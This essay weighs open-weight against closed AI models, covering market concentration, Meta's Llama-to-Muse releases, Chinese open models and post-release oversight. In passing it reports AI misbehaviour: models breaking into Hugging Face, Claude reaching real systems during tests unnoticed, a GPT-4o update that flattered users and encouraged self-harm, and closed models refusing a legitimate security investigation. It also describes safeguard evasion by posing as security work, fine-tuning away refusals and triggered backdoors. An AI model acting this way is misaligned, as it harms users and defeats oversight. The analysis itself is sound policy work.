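Published weights let other people build on a finished model. By March 2026 developers had published more than 100,000 adapted versions of Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, according to *Two Loops* (2026) by the USCC, which advises the US Congress on China. But Alibaba alone decides what goes into the next Qwen model and whether to publish it.

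Outsiders also can't easily rebuild a model from what its developer releases. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's definition. A Swiss public consortium, however, trained a national model on public supercomputers and published the weights, data and code. This suggests that public money can buy independence in training, but the model is not at the frontier.

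Open developers may also depend on closed ones. In joint findings published in November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party concluded that much of the apparent progress of Chinese models rests on capabilities extracted from American ones. According to the committees' chairmen, Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect answers from closed American models and reproduce their abilities. The chairmen want tougher policy towards China, and the finding does not establish how much of the progress came this way. But to the extent that they are right, some open models stay close to the frontier only because closed developers keep advancing it.

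### Who supplies the models

The most widely quoted figure on concentration is that three companies account for 88 percent of American enterprises' use of language models through programming interfaces. Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025) give this figure in *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, a report by the investment firm Menlo Ventures, and put Anthropic's share at 40 percent, OpenAI's at 27 and Google's at 21.

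The shares are estimates of spending. In November 2025 Menlo surveyed 495 American decision-makers, asked what proportion of their AI work used each model, weighted the answers by the size of the business and compared the results with published finances. Menlo discloses that it has invested in Anthropic, the company at the top of its table. Its figure was still circulating in September 2026, although it predates that year's leading open models.

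Tully and colleagues put the share of open models at 11 percent, down from 19 percent a year earlier, with Chinese models at only 1 percent. This probably understates how much companies use them. Open models are cheap, so their share of spending is smaller than their share of use, and a company that runs one on its own servers may not pay for a programming interface. Evidence from 2026 also suggests rapid growth. By August, a single hosting company, Fireworks, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's interface at the end of March, according to SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up?*. The House Homeland Security Committee found that Chinese open models were already widely used across the American economy, but that much of this use was hard to track.

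Researchers rely on open models far more than businesses do. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) looked at scientific papers that used only one family of language models. Qwen was used in 22 percent of them, or half of those that used an open-weight model, which implies that about 44 percent used one. Many experiments require access to a model's weights, so research is probably where openness has already shifted the most control.

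### An example with numbers

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the companies' market shares in percent. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and a hundred equal companies score 100. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market that scores above 1,800 is highly concentrated. The three largest shares in Menlo's data alone give 40² + 27² + 21² = 2,770.

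In an invented example, four closed developers supply all the models that businesses use, with 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of the market. The index for models is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. Two companies supply the chips, with 80 and 20 percent, so the index for chips is 6,400 + 400 = 6,800.

Now suppose that a quarter of each developer's business moves to open models that customers run themselves. The closed developers keep 30, 22.5, 15 and 7.5 percent of the market, and the squares of those shares add up to 1,687.5. If 25 customers of equal size have moved, and each counts as its own supplier with 1 percent, they add only 25 to that total. But if they all downloaded their models from the same developer, and that developer counts as the supplier, its 25 percent share adds 625.

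| Illustrative market | Index before | Index after |
|---|---|---|
| Models, counted by who controls the running copy | 3,000 | about 1,713 |
| Models, counted by who trained them | 3,000 | about 2,313 |
| Chips | 6,800 | 6,800 |

The chip index stays the same as long as the customers who moved buy chips in the same proportions as the closed developers did. If those customers use chips less efficiently than a large data centre does, the chipmakers will sell more.

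The gap between the two results for models matters in practice because the actual supply of open models is itself concentrated. Lambert and Brand found that 69 percent of the adapted models published in February 2026 were based on Qwen. That share alone contributes 4,761 to a concentration index for base models, far more than Menlo's three leading companies together contribute to their index. Interconnects attributes this pattern to the number of competitors. Only about four companies sell important closed models, while many more publish open ones, and most developers choose from a few favourites.

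But a 69 percent share of open models gives Alibaba much less power than the same share of closed models would. It can't raise the price of a Qwen model people have already downloaded, or take it away. It does still influence what those models are like. Tse and colleagues warn that when many applications rely on a few base models, a flaw in one model can cause failures in all the applications built on it, and a fix reaches only the developers who choose to install it.

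### How good the alternative is

A customer gains little from being able to leave a closed supplier if the open alternative is much worse. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open models lag behind closed ones. He took an open model's score on an index of general benchmarks and found the first day when a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well.

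On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind closed models. The gap between open and closed models has not steadily narrowed since 2024. At release, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind.

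Other measures give broadly similar results. Epoch AI, a research group with its own capability index, found that the best open models had lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. Mozilla estimated a lag of about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks models can complete.

These figures may understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models?* compared the two on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months where the questions were public, but eight to ten months where they were private. Developers can tune a model towards a public test, and the test's questions can end up in the training data by accident. If the same difference holds for late-2026 models, the gap is longer than three months. The gap also varies by task, and the gap in cyber capability differs from the overall one.

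Raschka also notes that closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. His three months are therefore how far users of open models trail the closed companies' paying customers. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic are further ahead, and when other companies publish their weights, outsiders still don't get access to the models those staff use.

Once an open model summarises a hospital's notes well enough, the hospital may gain little from a better closed one. But Interconnects argues that the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, which is why many people still pay for them. Open release therefore spreads control over established uses of AI first, while a few companies remain the only suppliers for the newest ones.

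### Hosting and reach

A company without its own chips can rent an open model from a hosting company. Once the weights are published, several hosts can compete to offer the same model, whether or not its developer intended this. A dissatisfied customer can then switch hosts and keep the prompts, tests and fine-tuning it has built around the model. With a closed model, the customer can choose only among the outlets the developer has approved.

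A few companies may still come to dominate hosting, as the volume at Fireworks suggests, because a large host can keep its chips busier and charge less. Hosts can also log requests, suspend accounts and raise prices, much as a closed developer can, but customers can protect themselves by moving to another host that has the same weights.

Open weights have less effect on which products people use. Menlo estimated that businesses spent $7.2 billion in 2025 on general assistants, a market led by ChatGPT Enterprise, Claude for Work and Microsoft Copilot. A rival that downloads an equally good model doesn't get the leading companies' customers, brands or place in the office software people already use.

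Newcomers have more room in AI applications as a whole, where Tully and colleagues put start-ups' share at 63 percent, up from 36 percent a year earlier. Some established companies and start-ups build on open models. Airbnb relies heavily on Qwen for its customer-facing features, and the coding company Cursor built a model of its own on Qwen. This does not prove that open weights opened the market to newcomers, since most spending on models still went to three closed suppliers.

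In these cases, the business chooses the model, and its customers usually don't know which one. The freedom that comes with open weights therefore goes mostly to organisations with technical staff.

### Whether openness helps large companies

Three months before the OpenAI crisis, David Gray Widder of Cornell Tech, Sarah West of the AI Now Institute and Meredith Whittaker of the Signal Foundation criticised the case for openness in *Open (For Business)* (2023). They argued that companies use the word "open" so loosely that it is often "more aspiration or marketing than technical descriptor". In the version that Nature later published, *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, they concluded that openness alone does not change the concentration of power in AI.

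Widder and colleagues argue that developers need data, labour, software tools and computing power as well as weights, and that large companies control much of this. A small company that adapts an open model still rents computers from one of them, and very likely uses PyTorch or TensorFlow, free toolkits that came from Meta and Google. The large companies can easily adopt anything it builds with those tools. Widder and colleagues also argue that ideas about "open" taken from ordinary software make AI sound more democratic than it is, and that companies can use these ideas to oppose regulation.

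Later events support much of this. By March 2026, Nvidia, which sells the chips that the models run on, had the most downloads among the newer American developers of open models. Amazon, which released Ergo, rents out computers. Alibaba also has a large cloud business, and Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* suggests that people who build on Qwen may bring more business to Chinese cloud companies. For such companies, a free model is a way to sell something else. Openness can therefore weaken one group of large companies while strengthening another, though this does not make the releases less useful to others.

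Defenders of openness reply that lower prices and the freedom to leave a supplier are themselves a form of power. Hrant Kostanyan makes this case in the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026), where he compares using a closed model to renting and using an open one to owning. Owners can keep sensitive data on their own machines and don't have to accept new terms. Customers of closed models saw the risk of renting in June 2026, when the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Kostanyan has an interest in the argument too, because he works for Reflection, a company that develops open models. The Open Source Initiative's *We Must Open the Frontier* (2026) also argues that open models promote competition through local control and lower costs.

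His best example is the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. When Hugging Face's security staff tried to analyse the attack, leading closed models refused to help because their safeguards treated the investigation as hacking. The staff instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. Without it, they would have depended on companies like OpenAI.

Prices offer some further support. In August 2026 OpenAI announced price cuts of 80 percent and 20 percent for two of its models, and Anthropic dropped a planned increase for one of its own. *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* (Liu, 2026) attributes these decisions to Chinese competition. This is plausible, given that Mozilla found the best open model was only three points behind the leading closed model and cost 60 percent as much. But OpenAI and Anthropic also compete with each other, and the cost of running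 models was already falling, so open models can't be the only cause.

Businesses seldom switch AI suppliers. In a 2025 survey by Menlo, only 11 percent of teams had changed supplier in the previous year, while 66 percent had moved to a newer model from the same supplier, according to The National Law Review's *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI*. Either most customers were satisfied or switching was more trouble than it was worth. A credible threat to switch can still lower prices when few customers do so, and the price cuts of 2026 may be an example.

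The economist Albert Hirschman argued that people badly served by an organisation can leave it ("exit") or try to change it from within ("voice"). Open weights make exit easier for customers but don't give anyone a voice in what OpenAI or Alibaba trains next. Widder and her colleagues' critique is therefore strongest on the future of the technology, while the defenders' reply is strongest on the use of existing models.

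### Chinese leadership in open models

By March 2026, people had downloaded Chinese open models 1.15 billion times from Hugging Face, compared with 723 million downloads of American ones. Lambert and Brand, who compiled these totals, found that China had overtaken the United States the previous summer. Qwen alone accounted for 942 million downloads. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, Chinese models handled about 73 percent of open-model traffic in January 2026.

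Download counts are a rough measure because automated systems may fetch the same small model thousands of times, while a company can download a large model once and serve it to a million customers. Lambert and Brand found the same trend in the other data they examined, though not for every type of model. OpenAI's larger open model, GPT-OSS 120B, had far more downloads than any other model of similar size.

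Chinese companies have practical reasons to publish their weights. American export controls limit their supply of advanced chips, so they struggle to serve many users while training new models. If they publish the weights, others can run the models on their own chips. Tech Policy Press adds that open release brings a start-up attention from investors and skilled staff. The Chinese government also encourages open release. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for seizing a "rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", as quoted by The Wire China.

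Open release has spread power between countries. In 2023 American companies held the weights of every frontier model, and by December 2026 anyone could download a Chinese model about three months behind the best closed one. Lauryn Williams of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington policy institute, warns in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (2026) that America's frontier-model strategy may be losing ground to a cheaper open alternative. The Chinese models don't have to be the best to spread. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open source AI* describes them as offering about 90 percent of the capability at a fraction of the cost.

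Open release has also created a new dependence on Chinese models. The chairmen of two House committees compare it to the spread of equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. American telephone companies bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen note that some new licences for Chinese models already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

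The comparison is only partly convincing. Unlike a telephone company's equipment, which needs spare parts and updates from its supplier, a downloaded model keeps working without its developer. But the chairmen are right that a model is harder to trace than a radio mast, since people can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. Kostanyan, who defends openness, also raises the possibility of censorship and outside control, and wants countries to develop their own open models.

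Users depend on Chinese developers mainly for the next model. Cheung and Wang see Beijing moving towards a system in which developers could release basic models freely, frontier models would face a security review, and the most sensitive ones would stay in China. Nobody could take back Kimi K3.1 Pro under that system, but its users might not get a successor. Without one, they would quickly fall further behind the closed frontier. By Raschka's figures, the model was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind on 3 December.

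Other open developers might fill the gap. The House committees found in November that the United States lacked an open model that could compete with Chinese ones on price and performance, and Amazon released Ergo on 1 December. The lead in open models has also changed quickly. The French company Mistral accounted for 57 percent of new adapted models in December 2023, and Meta's Llama for 44 percent in August 2024, before Qwen overtook both. Developers could switch each time only because another company had paid to train a better model and chosen to let them download it freely.

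## Meta's changes of course on openness, from Llama to Muse

In 2023 advocates of open release could point to Meta, a very large company that let others download its models. Meta's conduct since then is a good test of their claim that openness frees the public from depending on any one company's decisions. The table lists Meta's main language models and the terms on which outsiders could get the weights.

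| Date | Model | Who could download the weights | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Llama | Researchers whom Meta approved, then anyone after a leak | Non-commercial research only |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | Anyone who accepted the licence | Separate licence for companies with more than 700 million monthly users |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 | Anyone who accepted the licence | Same limit, and a "Built with Llama" label |
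| April 2025 | Llama 4 | As before, except people and companies based in the European Union | Same limit and label |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Nobody outside Meta | |
| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Anyone | Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence |
| October 2026 | Muse Wonder | Nobody outside Meta | |
| October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Anyone who accepts the licence | Separate agreement for larger firms that host it, a label, some forbidden uses |

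### The Llama years

The limit of 700 million users in Llama 2's licence affected only a handful of companies, mostly Meta's competitors, and Meta could refuse them a licence altogether. The licence also barred everyone from using the model's output to improve other language models, a rule Meta dropped with Llama 3.1.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, made his main case for openness in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, an essay published when Llama 3.1 came out. He argued that companies and governments wanted models they could adapt, run on their own machines and keep using if a supplier changed its terms. His argument drew on Meta's experience with Apple, which had long restricted what Meta could build for the iPhone. On safety, he expected large institutions with plenty of computing power to keep smaller malicious users in check. He wrote that Meta could afford to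 give its models away because "selling access to AI models isn't our business model".

Zuckerberg had never promised to publish everything. In a podcast interview in April 2024, he said that Meta would hold a model back if its abilities changed so much that release seemed irresponsible. In July 2025, he wrote in a note called *Personal Superintelligence* that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

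By then Llama had "ultimately underwhelmed Silicon Valley", according to *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI* (Griffin and Wagner, 2026). Zuckerberg created Meta Superintelligence Labs under Alexandr Wang. LeCun, the company's best-known advocate of openness, announced in November 2025 that he was leaving.

### Closed, then partly open

The new group released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026. People could use it through Meta's website and app, but Meta did not release the weights. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* reports that the model came close to the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in independent tests. *Life After Llama* notes that Muse Spark was weaker at coding and at agentic work, meaning long tasks that a model carries out with software tools.

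Zuckerberg wrote the same day that the Muse family would include "new open source models", according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). The software engineer Addy Osmani described a sense of loss that many developers who had built on Llama still felt. He sympathised with Meta, since competition, safety and regulation gave it reasons for caution. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, an essay on national AI projects, quotes what appears to be Meta's assessment that Muse Spark was "not suitable for open sourcing" in its current form.

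On 10 August Zuckerberg argued in *The Future is for Everyone* that safety rests on a "balance of power". He rejected the idea that AI is so dangerous that only an extreme concentration of power can make it safe. ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) quotes his complaint that most other laboratories build AI for companies and governments, which would favour institutions over individuals. Meta released Muse Glimmer that day, a 30-billion-parameter model that can run on a personal computer. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) welcomed its unrestrictive licence. Meta also promised an open version of the larger Muse Spark 1.2.

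Meta kept that promise about two months later, by which time it had stronger models. On 12 October it launched Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, which Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) calls its most capable models. They were available only through Meta's API and its coding product. Lambert's *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (2026) places them behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on traditional benchmarks and about level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

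Muse Spark Open followed on 15 October, with 816 billion parameters. It was Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training, since an open model has to work without the safeguards that Meta runs on its own services. Meta had already released version 1.3 as a closed model.

Muse Spark Open was still a substantial release. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes it running on two linked Apple desktop computers with about a terabyte of combined memory. Lambert ranked it above the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 but below GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. In Meta's own tests, it scored 76.4 on a coding benchmark, against Kimi K3's 85, but beat every rival Meta listed at choosing and using software tools. By December, Amazon's Ergo had overtaken it as the best American open model.

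### What the new licence takes back

Anyone can adapt Muse Spark Open or build it into a product for free, but a company that sells access to the model on its own servers may need Meta's agreement, depending on its revenue. Riley (2026), in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*, puts the threshold at $20 million in gross revenue over 12 months. Lambert puts it at $20 million a month, which would exempt many more companies. The licence also forbids military and critical infrastructure uses.

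This condition affects more people than Llama 2's did, because most users of a model this large will rent it from a host. If the larger hosts all need Meta's agreement, users' freedom to change hosts is less useful, and Meta regains some influence over who offers the model and at what price. For now customers have a choice, because Meta launched the model with several competing hosts, including Fireworks and Together AI.

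Lambert adds that the conditions cover the model's output, which leaves it unclear whether developers may use that output to train other models. In August Zuckerberg had defended this practice, known as distillation, on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". Lambert expects many developers to ignore the licence and Meta to pursue only the worst violations. He considers such licences an unnecessary risk for a company trying to win developers back.

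### Meta's reasons

Meta cites safety both for publishing weights and for withholding them. When it released Muse Spark Open, it described open models as part of how safety research advances across the field. Wang said that, for security and performance reasons, Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). Kitson contrasts this with Zuckerberg's suggestion on a podcast that competitors keeping their most powerful models secret could be dangerous.

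The two positions are compatible if Meta is releasing its models in stages, as Seger and colleagues recommended in 2023. Meta first offered Muse Spark 1.2 under its own control, then gave it more safety training and published it. Meta reported that the model had met the release thresholds in its safety framework but had not yet published the full evaluation.

Analysts mostly give commercial reasons for Meta's changes of course. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* suggests that Meta closed its models to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI, then returned to open weights because running AI had become expensive and businesses wanted control of their models. Lambert explains that revenue limits like the one in Meta's licence let a developer negotiate a share of what hosts earn. *Meta Sparks A Price War* points out that advertising can pay for Meta's models, so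 the company can also afford to give them away or sell them cheaply.

One of Zuckerberg's reasons from 2024 also no longer held, because Meta now sold access to its models and publishing the best one would let other hosts sell the same thing. This probably explains much of the change. But the timing of Muse Spark Open fits both the commercial and the safety explanations, since by October Meta had given the model more safety training and was also selling something better. A clearer test would be whether Meta publishes a model it considers safe while that model is still its best product.

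### Past releases and future ones

Supporters of openness are right that a developer cannot take back a model people have already downloaded. After Meta kept Muse Spark closed in April 2026, a company that had downloaded Llama 2 in July 2023 could still run the same file, and Meta had no technical means of stopping it.

Meta has slightly less legal control over Muse Glimmer than it had over Llama 2. Muse Glimmer's Apache licence grants permanent rights that Meta cannot withdraw from anyone who complies with it. Llama 2's licence let Meta end the rights of a user who broke its terms, and required that user to delete the model. Meta would struggle to enforce deletion against someone with a copy at home, but a hospital or a bank would probably comply.

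An old model also loses value as others improve. Between Llama 4 in April 2025 and Muse Glimmer in August 2026, Meta published no successor to its main open models. Anyone who wanted a better one had to wait or switch to another developer's model. When Meta returned to open weights, it still chose which model to publish, when, and on what terms.

Fewer people control those decisions than controlled OpenAI's in 2023. Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta through a special class of shares, so directors who tried to dismiss him could expect to lose their seats. People who turned to Meta to avoid depending on OpenAI's six directors therefore came to depend on one man for the next model. He may use that power well, and in October he did what he had promised in August, but an executive's manifesto gives outsiders no right to the next model's weights.

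### Other open developers

Advocates of openness can answer that the public doesn't need Meta in particular. When Meta stopped publishing its model weights, developers still had Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi, and by October 2026 the American start-up Reflection had announced an open model called Beam. Competition also limits what Meta's executives can do. If Constellation Research is right about the executives' motives, customers who wanted control of their models helped bring Meta back to open weights.

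This is a good answer as long as the developers decide independently. Suppose five of them each have a 30 percent chance of closing their next model. If their decisions are unrelated, the chance that all five close is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2 percent. But if there is a 20 percent chance that a single event will make all five close, the chance is at least 20 percent, no matter how many of them would otherwise have stayed open.

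A government order could be such an event for Chinese developers. Leaving aside Muse Spark Open and Beam, Lambert counted more than 20 Chinese open models that beat the best Western one. In July 2026 Chinese authorities talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). That month, Shen (2026), in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, relayed analysts' warnings that the rules might soon change. Xi Jinping encouraged open source in a speech a few days later, but Tech Policy Press notes that he also called for "security and controllability" and concludes that Beijing had not decided how to balance the two.

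On 16 October China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. They would cover deploying abroad any model that contains restricted technology, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. This could encourage developers to sell access to their best models and keep the weights at home. But the ministry also proposed simpler licensing for open-source exports and exempted technology already released to the public. The outright bans are narrower. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a report in the state newspaper Global Times, mentions bans on the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data and of AI agents that serve defence or core government functions.

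The draft worried outside observers, but few thought that China had already closed its models. In *A Closing Door on Open Weights*, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington policy institute, saw a potential shift in Beijing's long-standing policy. Two weeks before the draft appeared, Fedasiuk (2026) had written in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* that the most powerful Chinese models were unlikely to remain freely downloadable. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argued that Beijing was making clear that it could cut off the supply, but was not doing so.

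The evidence since then supports this last reading. Moonshot published the weights of its leading model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 4 November, while the ministry was still taking comments on the draft.

Chinese developers are also adding restrictions for commercial reasons. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House's China committee found in November that the "monetization phase" of China's open-weight strategy had begun, with separate terms for some large commercial users. Alibaba offered Qwen3-Max, its largest model of 2025, only as a closed service while it published smaller ones. Meta's policy of October 2026 is similar. Chinese and American developers both have to pay for training and want income from their best models, so they may close them even if no government tells them to.

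### Publicly funded models

Governments could reduce this dependence by paying for open models themselves, but many national projects build on a company's weights. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* counts six that used models from the French company Mistral, including projects in Denmark, Bulgaria and Poland, and warns that many others would need a new model to build on if Meta stopped publishing its frontier models. Chinese weights are the obvious substitute, but CFG's *Towards European open digital ecosystems* argues that European countries would then exchange one dependency for another.

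A project that trains its own model, as the Swiss consortium did, avoids the problem. Its funders can require publication as a condition of funding, which gives the public a firmer claim on the next model than a chief executive's promise does. A later government could still cut the budget, but voters could hold it responsible. The main obstacle is cost. Meta trained Muse Wonder in a data centre that draws power on the scale of a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

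## What outsiders can check, and developers can correct, after release

After a model's release, people will find faults that its developer missed. How anyone can respond depends on whether they can inspect the model, monitor its use, repair it or withdraw it.

| Power | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Customers can test its behaviour. Deeper access needs the developer's consent. | Anyone with enough computing power can test, study and alter it. |
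| Monitor | The developer can log and search its customers' requests. | Hosts can log their own customers' requests. Nobody sees private use. |
| Repair | The developer can change the model for all customers at once. | The developer can publish a new version, but users decide whether to adopt it. |
| Withdraw | The developer can switch it off. | The developer can stop offering it, but existing copies still work. |

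### Inspection

Outsiders who have a model's weights can test it without permission. They can follow what happens inside the model as it produces an answer, which a programming interface does not normally show. They can also fine-tune a copy to see what an attacker could turn it into.

Outside testing matters most when a developer discloses little. The Chinese company Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 in June 2026 without publishing any cybersecurity test results. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested the model and found it about as capable as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. GLM-5.2 refused none of the potentially harmful hacking and biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

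But nobody can tell from a model's weights which texts the developer used for training, which dangers it tested for, or which bad results it withheld. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security firm Graphistry suggested Z.ai might have built GLM-5.2 from the answers of two closed American models. The public weights did not settle the question, and Z.ai did not respond to Axios. Several contributors also often work on an open model in turn, and one of them can plant a harmful behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. A tester who never uses the trigger may miss the behaviour.

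Closed developers grant deeper access by agreement. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has a research agreement with Google DeepMind, and OpenAI let METR examine its internal monitoring. The company chooses who gets access, when, and to what, but these agreements can cover things that published weights leave out, such as usage records and unreleased models. Someone who downloads Kimi K3, for example, learns nothing about how Moonshot supervises its next model. Good oversight needs both published weights and access by agreement.

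### Monitoring, repair and withdrawal

A developer that runs its own models can search the records of what they did, whereas nobody has complete records for an open model. In July 2026 Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which Claude had reached real systems. Staff came across transcripts the search had missed in August, while gathering material for METR, and found an incident from January that nobody had noticed. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. The episode shows that a company may be slow to find a problem even with complete records.

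Honest users often want to keep their requests hidden from a model's developer. A hospital can protect patient data by running an open model on its own machines, but a criminal can hide requests the same way. Tse and colleagues, whose framework Z.ai co-wrote, point out that users of an open model can also remove the markers that identify text or images as AI-generated, so developers lose that trace as well.

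A developer can correct a closed model more fully than an open-weight one, as two OpenAI cases illustrate. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which then powered ChatGPT. Outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025 and that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI could have published a corrected version, but could not have replaced the copies people had already downloaded.

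However, the faulty GPT-4o was itself an update customers had not asked for. People who run an open model can keep the version that works and fix some faults themselves by fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues warn that fine-tuning even on harmless data sometimes weakens a model's safeguards by accident.

Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and that modified open image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. This material is among the best-documented harms of open release, and withdrawing the original models would not stop its production.

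People misuse closed models too. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool, Claude Code, in attacks on about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. The attackers got past the model's safeguards by presenting the attacks as legitimate security work. But Anthropic noticed the activity, closed the accounts and warned the victims. A developer could have done none of this if the attackers had been running an open model on their own computers.

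### Marginal risk and OpenAI's tests before an open release

A list of harms done with open models does not show how much harm openness added, because some of the people responsible would have found another way. Researchers therefore try to estimate marginal risk. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, describes this as the degree to which a model increases risk beyond what is already within reach. A model that explains how to pick a lock only as well as a library book does has a marginal risk close to zero, but the marginal risk may be large if the model guides a novice through steps that previously took a trained locksmith.

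OpenAI tried to measure this before it released gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how its staff modified the model as an attacker might. They trained it to stop refusing requests, then to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web; for cybersecurity, they used hacking exercises. They then compared the altered model with other developers' open models and with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below its High threshold in both fields.

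Overall, the altered gpt-oss did worse than o3 in both fields, but Zhang reports that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below o3 on a biology test of practical know-how and troubleshooting. DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, which anyone could already download, did about as well. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. OpenAI concluded that its release might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open models but would not advance them much, and it published the weights.

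The design improved on testing only the model as released. Testing an open model's refusals shows how it behaves for people who use it unchanged, but attackers will probably modify it first. OpenAI's comparison with other open models also addressed marginal risk directly.

But the tests showed only what OpenAI's staff could get from the model in 2025. Someone with better training methods or better software for running the model might get more from the same weights in 2027. The scores measured answers and exercises, not whether a person with the model could make a weapon. They also depended on OpenAI judging correctly, before release, which closed model was safe enough to serve as a yardstick. Tse and colleagues sensibly conclude that developers should set lower warning thresholds for models they intend to publish.

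### The cyber gap as warning time

Testers have compared open and closed models most closely on hacking. In July 2026 the UK's AISI published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. The easiest tasks were meant for people with some general technical background, and the hardest for specialists with ten years' experience. The open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it.

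In a longer test, models had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier. AISI therefore put the gap between open and closed models at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. It treats this test as weaker evidence because it has few such networks and none has active defenders. AISI also made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. GLM-5.2 was also cheaper to use, at an estimated $46 per run on the simulated network, compared with about $85 for Opus 4.5.

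In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated the gap at six to seven months, based on the newer GLM-5.3. The Decoder reported that Lyptus Research had earlier estimated about 5.7 months. The three groups used different tests and models, so their figures do not show that the gap grew between July and October. About half a year is a reasonable working estimate, which is somewhat longer than the gap in general capability.

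AISI describes this gap as preparation time. When a closed model first shows a new ability to attack software, defenders who have access to it can look for the flaws it would exploit and fix them before an open model gains the same ability. Anthropic tried to use the gap this way with Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026 and offered only to selected defenders through Project Glasswing. These defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

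But after a flaw is found, someone must still fix it and users must install the fix. Suppose a closed model gains some ability on 1 January and an open model matches it on 1 July. A software company gets access to the closed model in March and publishes a fix in May, but a hospital that uses the software does not install the fix until August. Despite six months' warning, the hospital is exposed for a month. Organisations that never get access to the closed model depend entirely on others to find and fix flaws during those six months.

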